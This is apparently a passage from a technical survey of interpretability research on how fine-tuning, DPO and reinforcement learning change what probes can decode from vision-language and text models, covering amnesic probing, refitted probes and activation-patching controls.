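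Yoshida and colleagues ran the same linear probes before and after fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on their diagrams of nodes and arrows. They call the earlier checkpoint pre-trained, but it is the Instruct version, which had already been instruction-tuned. The comparison therefore measures the effect of further training on diagrams, not of instruction tuning.

The fine-tuning set had 4,900 diagrams, 100 for each possible answer about the eleven properties, and the model went through it ten times. The diagrams came from a different random seed than those used to train the probes. Instead of updating all the weights, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

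W′ = W + s × BA

where s is a constant and A and B are two narrow matrices. In this study BA had rank 4, so the correction to a matrix could act along only four directions, and it applied only to some of the matrices in the attention layers. One version of the fine-tuning added corrections to the language model alone, and the other added them to the vision encoder as well. These are the percentages of right answers for six of the properties:

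| Property | Before | Language model tuned | Both tuned | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.5 | 12.5 |
| Number of arrows into A | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 20 |
| Number of arrows out of A | 40.6 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 20 |
| Whether A and B are connected | 81.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 50 |
| Direction of the arrow between A and B | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 50 |
| Whether a path leads from A to B | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 50 |

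In both versions, the probes' accuracy by layer and the places in the image where they did well looked much the same as before. Yoshida and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers, so a change of a few points could be hard to notice.

They conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use information it already had. For the vision encoder, the evidence for this doesn't depend on the probes. With the encoder frozen, the model's accuracy on arrow direction rose from 53.9 to 70.8 percent, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to get about 71 percent right. Compared with tuning the language model alone, training the encoder too added only 1.9 points on direction but 8.9 points on paths, which require following two arrows. It also did 7.3 points worse on arrows into A and 5.5 points worse on colour. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how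 many of these differences are due to chance.

The case is weaker for the language model. Yoshida and colleagues warn that LoRA may have changed nonlinear processing or the last steps before the answer, which linear probes could miss. They also note that rank 4 may be too low to change the overall arrangement of the activations. Full fine-tuning on the same diagrams might have changed the probe scores.

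A probe at the position where the model starts its answer would be especially informative, because the model's choice between two one-word answers is close to a linear function of the last layer's activations there. After fine-tuning, a linear probe at that position should therefore be able to reach about 71 percent accuracy on arrow direction. If a probe could also do so before fine-tuning, the information was already there but the model's answers didn't reflect it. If not, fine-tuning changed what a linear probe can read at that position.

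Some of the gain on arrow direction may also come from learning what the answers mean. The options were "forward" and "backward", and the question doesn't say which one means an arrow from A to B. A model could recognise the arrow's direction and still have to guess which word to use. Repeating the test with the options "A to B" and "B to A" would show how much this matters. Learning what the answers mean can't explain the gains in counting arrows, though, since those answers are numbers.

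The starting score may also be low because few training examples describe the direction of arrows. Yoshida and colleagues searched the training data of an older model, LLaVA-1.5, for texts that mention arrows, and used a language model to judge which of them describe a direction. They found 161 among 558,128 examples for connector alignment (about 0.03 percent) and 646 among 665,298 for instruction tuning (about 0.1 percent). Qwen3-VL's data may be different, but this explanation would fit Farah's earlier observation that multimodal performance depends heavily on the training set.

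The design controls well for language priors. Every diagram comes with the same question about a property, and all answers are equally common, so the text doesn't help a probe predict the answer. The added "absent" diagrams also block the local-colour shortcut.

### Preference training compared with supervised fine-tuning

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, compared how two kinds of training affect the vision encoder. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, and SFT for supervised fine-tuning.) They combined Qwen2.5 language models with SigLIP2 encoders, trained the connector, and then trained the whole model on 3.2 million examples. From each resulting model, they trained two versions on the same 20,000 examples, each of which contains an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

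The first version used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one. The second used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. Song and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, although in this study the model learns from a fixed set of answers and doesn't try out its own.

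They then detached the encoder and connector from each finished model. They trained a linear probe to identify the main object in ImageNet pictures, and a small nonlinear probe to classify each patch of pictures from ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. The second probe tests whether the activations show where things are.

To check that the result wasn't specific to DPO, they also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method has the model produce several answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. The scores are percentages:

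| Model | Probe | After SFT | After DPO or GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-L with Qwen2.5-1.5B (DPO) | ImageNet | 48.53 | 50.51 | +1.98 |
| SigLIP2-L with Qwen2.5-1.5B (DPO) | Patches | 30.18 | 30.89 | +0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (GRPO) | ImageNet | 52.01 | 53.94 | +1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (GRPO) | Patches | 33.71 | 35.54 | +1.83 |

The differences are small but consistent. DPO also did better on patches for all six encoders tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the language model mattered more on ImageNet. With DPO, an encoder trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher than the same encoder trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

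SFT and DPO used the same number of examples but different training signals and amounts of computation. DPO also used the rejected answers, so it processed two answers per question instead of one. Its learning rate was smaller because the two methods work best at different rates. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer comparison would give SFT the rejected answers too.

The data may also have favoured DPO, because it came from a dataset built for preference training. When the researchers kept only examples with short preferred answers, which are closer to ordinary SFT data, DPO's lead on 16 benchmarks shrank from 1.9 to 0.8 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 1.7 to 0.5 with Qwen2.5-3B. The benchmarks measure the models' answers, so DPO's lead in probe scores may have shrunk by a different amount.

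A bigger limitation is that the probes compare the two finished encoders only with each other, not with the encoder they started from. The difference shows which method leaves the better encoder for these probes, but not whether DPO improved the encoder or supervised fine-tuning damaged it. On MMLU, a text-only exam, the model with Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 46.8 percent after DPO. Better vision can't explain that gap, so supervised fine-tuning may have harmed the whole model, including its encoder.

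Song and colleagues also ran an experiment that included the original encoder. They froze three versions of SigLIP2, attached each to a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained each new model on 737,000 examples, which is a bit like using a whole language model as the probe. The average over the 16 benchmarks was 52.4 with the original encoder, 54.6 with the SFT version and 55.6 with the DPO version. Here too, most of the 3.2-point gain came with the SFT version, and both the SFT and DPO versions had already been trained on the earlier 3.2 million examples.

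The gain may not come from the encoder alone, because the new models reused the first layer of the old connector. In a separate test that varied how much of the connector was kept, the DPO encoder with none of it is listed at 52.4, the same as the original encoder. The four category scores also match, though three are under different headings. Either this entry shows the original encoder's scores by mistake, or the DPO encoder brings no benefit without part of its connector. The probes are better evidence that the encoder itself differs, since DPO also led on ImageNet when the researchers probed the encoder without the connector.

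### Reinforcement learning over eleven checkpoints

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, followed a vision-language model (VLM), Qwen2.5-VL-3B, through a whole training stage. They used GRPO to train it separately on four tasks: crossing a grid without falling into holes, doing arithmetic with playing cards, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and finding objects in simulated rooms. Training raised the success rate from 15.6 to 78.1 percent on the grid and from 13.5 to 80.4 percent in Sokoban.

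The probes tested whether the activations contained simple facts about the picture, such as the number of holes or boxes. The researchers trained them on the starting model and on ten checkpoints spread over the 150 training steps. They probed the encoder's output, a middle layer of the language model (layer 17) and its last layer (layer 35). Like Sheta and colleagues, they used a nonlinear probe with 512 hidden units. They also repeated the grid experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B. In this table, the encoder scores are the lowest and highest over all the checkpoints, and the others are from before and after training, in percent:

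| Probe task and model | Encoder, range | Layer 17 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting holes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6–68.9 | 80.6 → 91.7 | 80.6 → 85.6 |
| Counting boxes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.7–23.6 | 47.9 → 63.6 | 46.4 → 60.7 |
| Counting holes, Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.6–74.4 | 78.9 → 85.0 | 88.9 → 91.7 |

The encoder's scores show no upward trend, while the language model's scores rise. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, most of the rise comes within the first three checkpoints after the start.

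Two of the flat encoder scores are weak evidence about whether the encoder improved. The probe for reading a card's value scored between 97.8 and 100 percent throughout, so it had almost no room to improve. The probe for counting boxes scored close to the 14.3 percent expected from guessing among seven equally common answers. Yet a probe on layer 17 of the language model scored 47.9 percent on the same pictures before any reinforcement learning. The language model gets all its information about a picture through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained far more about the boxes than the encoder probe could read. If training had made that information a little clearer, the encoder probe might easily have missed it.

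The test sets were also small, with 180 pictures for holes and 140 for boxes. A score of 67 percent on 180 pictures has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the study was unlikely to detect a change of two or three points. The larger gains at layer 17 are more convincing. The gains for Qwen2.5-VL-3B there are about 3 standard errors for holes and 2.7 for boxes, if the scores are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because every checkpoint was tested on the same pictures.

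The Sokoban maps get larger as the number of boxes increases, which is a likely shortcut. A probe could estimate the number of boxes from map size, and its score would rise if training made map size easier to decode. The pictures with holes don't have this problem, since every grid is four by four. As with the diagrams, the question is the same for every picture in a task, so the text can't reveal the answer.

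It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning updated the encoder's weights, since this is not specified in the description of the training setup. If the weights were frozen, the encoder's scores had to stay flat.

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right number of holes for 28.9 percent of the test pictures, though the probes at both language-model layers scored 80.6 percent. As in the diagram study, the model seems to have had information it didn't use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning increased the model's attention to the image. They divided the average attention an image position receives by the average over all positions. This ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358 during training, while the ratio for text positions fell from 2.70 to 2.66. The shift is small and doesn't by itself show that attention caused the better answers.

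They also trained a model with supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert games per task. Unlike the model trained with reinforcement learning, it did not get better at answering questions about the pictures. They ran no probes on the supervised model, so their results don't show whether supervised fine-tuning had damaged its encoder.

### Where the results agree

Three of the studies suggest that a model can get much better at answering visual questions without a better encoder. LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen throughout instruction tuning. The diagram study raised the score for arrow direction by 17 points with a frozen encoder, and in the reinforcement learning study, answers improved while the encoder's score stayed flat. Song and colleagues didn't probe the language model, but their results are compatible with this. When they attached the encoders to a fresh language model, the encoder trained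 with DPO scored one point higher than the one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

The results also partly agree that gains are larger in the middle layers. In LLaVA, the similarity between image and caption activations increased most in these layers. In all three comparisons in the reinforcement learning table, layer 17 gained more than layer 35, although the differences between the two gains are within chance variation.

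The studies differ on whether training changes what can be decoded from the language model with a probe. Probe scores rose after reinforcement learning but barely changed after fine-tuning on diagrams. One possible reason is the low rank of the LoRA updates. Another is that the probes differed, since Yoshida and colleagues used the best score among many image patches in each layer, which is often already high before fine-tuning. Running both kinds of probe on the same checkpoints would help separate these explanations.

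### The conflict over the vision encoder

Song and colleagues conclude that training after the initial stages reshapes the encoder, and that reinforcement learning does so more usefully than supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues find no consistent improvement in the encoder. The choice of model or algorithm can't explain this, because both studies trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. Much else was different:

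| | Song and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | GRPO against supervised fine-tuning | GRPO against the starting model |
| Training steps | 1,500 | 150 |
| Training task | Drawing boxes around objects | Games and navigation |
| Probe tasks | Naming objects, classifying patches | Counting, reading cards, naming objects |
| Test pictures | 50,000 in ImageNet's usual test set | 140 to 180 per task |

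Differences in measurement alone could explain the conflict. Suppose the original encoder would have scored 54 percent on ImageNet. If GRPO left it at 54 and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 52, Song and colleagues would find a two-point advantage for GRPO, and Zhang and colleagues would correctly find no change. The number of pictures could also matter. If GRPO raised the score by two points, the gain would be easy to detect with 50,000 pictures, where the standard error of a score is about 0.2 points, but indistinguishable from noise with 180.

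The length and content of the training may matter too. Training a model to draw boxes rewards it for locating objects precisely, which is close to what the patch probe tests, and ten times as many steps give the encoder more opportunity to change. The encoder may already be able to do everything needed to count holes in a simple grid.

For now, the difference in measurement seems the best explanation because it allows both results to be correct. A researcher could test it by running the ImageNet and patch probes on all eleven of Zhang and colleagues' checkpoints, then on the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. If that model scored below the starting checkpoint while the others stayed level, the advantage that Song and colleagues found would probably come from damage that reinforcement learning avoids. If the scores rose during reinforcement learning, the original probes were too imprecise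 or tested the wrong properties. If the scores didn't change under either training method, the next step would be to vary the length and task of the training.

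## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Fine-tuning on diagrams improved Qwen3-VL's answers while its probe scores stayed about the same, and reinforcement learning on grid puzzles raised both for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Neither result shows whether the model uses the property that the probe detects. Probe scores and task performance can combine in four ways, each with several explanations:

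| | Task performance rises | Task performance stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score rises | The model has new information and uses it; old information became easier to access; both scores benefit from a shortcut | The model encodes the property but doesn't use it; the task doesn't need the property; the probe relies on a shortcut |
| Probe score stays flat | The model makes better use of old information; a linear probe can't detect the change; the model learned a shortcut for the task | Nothing relevant changed; the model replaced one way of solving the task with another |

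Running the blind baseline at both checkpoints, for both the probe and the model's answers, tests for shortcuts, the easiest explanation to check.

A researcher can train a more powerful probe on the earlier checkpoint to test whether fine-tuning added information or made existing information easier to access. If this probe matches the linear probe's score on the later checkpoint, the information was probably present before fine-tuning. A lower score makes it more likely that fine-tuning added the information, though an even stronger probe might have found it in the earlier checkpoint. Running the more powerful probe on both checkpoints also helps when the model's answers improve but the linear probe's score doesn't, because it may detect a change that the linear probe misses.

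Fine-tuning may change which information a model uses even when both scores stay flat. A model that used to answer "yellow" because the text mentions a banana might now get the colour from the pixels, and its accuracy would be the same if most bananas in the dataset are yellow. A balanced control dataset would show the difference.

The remaining explanations differ in whether the model uses the property. To test this, researchers remove the property from the activations and measure how much worse the answers get. If probe accuracy and answer accuracy both rose after fine-tuning, but removing the property doesn't make the answers worse, the improvement in answers probably has another cause. If only answer accuracy rose, and removing the property lowers it more after fine-tuning than before, the model probably makes better use of information it already had.

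### Properties a model encodes without needing them

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a high probe score implies that a model needed the property for its training task. Their models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one experiment, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help a model choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

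They then trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the tense of new sentences, and did the same for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. These are the probe's accuracies for one of their recurrent networks, where guessing gives 50 percent:

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
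| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of the tense score came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pre-trained separately. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, the score fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. A researcher who probed only the finished model would have attributed information from the word vectors to training on the sentence task.

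Yet even networks with random starting vectors and no variation in tense reached 63.1 percent. To study this in a simpler setting, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to predict whether two strings of letters start with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Making the network smaller lowered the probe's accuracy but left the task accuracy about the same, so spare capacity may partly explain why models keep information the task doesn't require.

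### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions it used, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifier did practically no better than always choosing the most common label. For a single direction w of length one, the removal is

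h′ = h − (w · h)w

The full procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was about 94 percent before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
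| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase much more accurately than the 59 percent it would get by always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. They also report almost no correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for the task. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, so the phrase results are the stronger evidence.

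Those results apply to a particular task and layer. The word to be predicted was visible in the input, so BERT mostly had to reproduce it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7 percent, and removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. They removed the information just before the output layer, where BERT may already have finished using it.

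Removing a property at an earlier layer has a different problem, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

INLP can also remove far too much. BERT-base has 768 activations per word, so the procedure left almost nothing after removing 738 directions for grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with INLP and two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all others. LEACE also removes about one direction per label, with a mathematical guarantee that no linear information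 about the property remains in the data used to fit it. The two gave similar results, so the table shows only LEACE:

| Word accuracy after removing | Grammatical relation | 45 parts of speech | 12 parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, with INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| The property, with LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

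With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Results with LEACE support the original conclusion that BERT uses all three, but the loss from removing grammatical relations shrinks from 87 points to 7. The choice of method matters even more when comparing checkpoints, because if a training stage spreads a property over more directions, INLP will remove more directions and do more damage, even if the model uses the property no more than before.

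### Why removing one direction is not enough

Many researchers take a simpler approach and remove only the direction that the probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses a small example to show why this can't establish whether a model needs a property. Suppose a model stores an object's colour twice, in two activations that are both 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the probe happens to use the first. Removing the probe's direction sets the first activation to zero but doesn't change the second, which still encodes the colour.

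When two activations encode colour, a researcher might remove it from only the first. If the model's later layers use the second, the answers stay the same, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that colour doesn't matter. If they use the first, the answers get worse even though the colour is still available in the second. The experiment tests whether the model depends on the copy the researcher removed. To find out whether another copy remains, the researcher can train a new probe on the altered activations.

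Jiang did this with small models trained on tasks such as parity, where the model must track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For Mamba, a sequence model without attention, the probe's accuracy on parity was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after refitting. For a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, accuracy was 1.000 both times.

He then used INLP to remove many directions, and measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

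relative drop = (accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal) / (accuracy before removal − chance)

On parity and a task about reordering three objects, removing one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9 percent. INLP lowered it by between 78 and 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 4 percent. Jiang concludes that most of the performance depended on information that had looked unused.

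The evidence is clearest for Mamba-2 on parity, where INLP brought a refitted probe down to 0.517, close to the chance level of 0.5, and the model lost 97 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Several other cases are weaker by Jiang's own standard. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, lost the same share of its above-chance accuracy on parity, but a refitted probe still scored 0.859. Since the information was still there, that loss shows only that the model depended on the directions he removed. In one run of the original Mamba, the refitted probe fell to 0.514 but the model still solved the task, perhaps because it used a nonlinear encoding that INLP can't remove.

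Larger models store information more redundantly. In the pre-trained models that Jiang tested, removing 256 directions reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Refitting the probe is therefore especially important in multimodal models, which may also store the same property at hundreds of image positions.

### Replacing image patches

Yoshida and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL uses the information their probes found in diagrams of nodes and arrows. Working one layer at a time, they selected every image patch where the probe's accuracy was above chance and replaced the activations there with a single average, taken over all positions and all test images. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random patches, then compared the model's answers.

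The table gives results for four of the eleven properties. The last column shows how much further accuracy fell with the selected patches than with random ones. Each value comes from the layer with the largest difference, out of six in the encoder and language model.

| Property | Right answers, no intervention | Chance | Largest extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of node A | 78.4% | 20% | 55.7 points |
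| Colour of the arrow between A and B | 80.6% | 12.5% | 32.9 points |
| Whether A and B are connected | 81.2% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| Direction of the arrow between A and B | 53.9% | 50% | 0.6 points |

The result for arrow direction doesn't show that the model ignores the information. Its answers were only 3.9 points above chance, so destroying all information about direction would be expected to lower accuracy by only about that much. A more sensitive test would measure the probability of each answer. A model that nearly always answers "forward" gets half the questions right, but it may still give "forward" a slightly higher probability when that is correct, and the intervention could remove this difference. Accuracy could also fall further in the fine-tuned version, which answered about 71 percent correctly, but Yoshida and colleagues intervened only on models they had not fine-tuned.

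They give the same explanation for the small effect on whether two nodes are connected. But Qwen3-VL's accuracy on that question was 31 points above chance, so it had plenty of room to drop. A more likely reason is that few patches in the encoder had a probe accuracy above chance, so the intervention left most of the information in place. Refitting a probe on all the remaining patches together would help check this.

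The arrow-counting task had the opposite problem, because the probe beat chance at every patch in most layers. The selected and random patches were therefore the same, and so was the drop in accuracy from replacing them. When Yoshida and colleagues replaced only the half of the patches where the probe was more accurate, accuracy fell 14.9 to 21.7 points further than when they replaced a random half, except at the last layer tested.

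The 55.7-point drop on node shape shows that the model needs the patches around node A to name its shape, but not that it uses the signal the probe found. Replacing a patch's whole activation removes the node's letter and colour along with its shape, while many of the random patches show only white background. Replacing the patches of another node would be a better control. Removing only the directions that encode shape, then refitting the probe, would test whether the model uses that signal.

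### The same intervention at both checkpoints

To find out whether a training stage changed how much a model uses a property, the researcher needs to run the intervention before and after the stage:

1. Find the property's directions separately at each checkpoint, because the stage may have rotated them.
2. Remove them and refit the probe. The remaining score should be equally close to chance at both checkpoints.
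3. Remove as many random directions at each checkpoint, and average over several draws.
4. Compare the model's answers after the two kinds of removal, and divide the difference by the accuracy above chance that remains after random removal.

Here is an invented example with 2,000 questions that each have two possible answers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score for colour | 90% | 90% |
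| Right answers | 60% | 80% |
| Right answers, random directions removed | 60% | 78% |
| Right answers, colour removed | 58% | 54% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 20% | 86% |

The colour information is equally decodable at both checkpoints, but the answers depend on it much more after fine-tuning. The initial share of 20 percent is very uncertain because the model starts only ten points above chance. Its standard error is about 14 percentage points if the scores are independent, but the rise to 86 percent is much larger than that. If the probe score had risen from 60 to 90 percent while the share stayed at 86 percent, the better answers would more likely come from a change in the information itself.

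Researchers can also join the early layers of one checkpoint to the later layers of the other, as Laubrock did with text models. If the old early layers and new later layers do almost as well as the complete new model, the old activations already contained enough information, and the later layers learned to use it. The diagram study's model is one such combination because its encoder was frozen. If the new early layers improve the answers of the old later layers, the training stage changed the information in a way the old later layers could already use. If both combinations do badly, the two sets of layers may just be incompatible.

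A narrower version swaps only part of the activation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) takes the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's, then replaces the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the base model's. A rise in the model's loss on the fine-tuning data shows that the model relies on the change. As a control, the experiment repeats the swap along directions between the base model's activations at two random positions. This control is stricter than using random vectors because the model probably uses these directions in its ordinary processing. The same swap along a colour direction would test whether the change in how a model encodes colour causes its better answers.

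Measuring where activations changed most can't replace these tests. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four text models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated how much each connection in the fine-tuned models mattered by approximating the effect of replacing its activations with those from a corrupted input. The layers whose attention patterns had changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections. Because they measured importance only after fine-tuning, their results can't show whether fine-tuning changed which connections the models used. They do cite a 2024 case study by Prakash and colleagues in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking objects instead of building a new one.

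### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also change a model's answers because it creates activations that never occur with ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose normal values all lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They found that three common kinds of intervention moved the activations of real models away from their normal distribution.

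Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call a shift "pernicious" when it activates pathways the model doesn't normally use, or changes the model's behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure.

The choice of replacement affects this risk. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), setting activations to zero typically takes a model outside its normal range. An average, such as the one Yoshida and colleagues used, may also be unlike any single activation. Resampling partly avoids this by copying activations from another real input. A training stage could also make the model more sensitive to unusual activations, which would increase the drop even if the model used the property no more than before. The random control at each checkpoint helps detect this.

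Copying activations from another image also allows a more specific prediction. If the researcher replaces the activations for a red node with those for a blue node at the same place in an otherwise identical diagram, a model that uses these activations should answer "blue". General damage could also make the answer wrong, but it would be unlikely to produce the other image's colour consistently.

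An intervention can produce the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four text models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, but some interventions activated them. They could switch the pathways off to identify which interventions had worked only because of them.

Measuring how far the altered activation was from normal ones did not reliably identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, so misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to normal than genuine interventions did. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced each neuron in the later layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared.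 This test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within it.

In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without added pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one kind of intervention on a grammar task. That intervention used a direction optimized to change the answer, and Liu and Chen had excluded the directions that normally carry the information. Copying activations from a real image doesn't involve optimizing a direction, so it is probably less likely to rely on neurons outside their normal range, but Liu and Chen did not test multimodal models.
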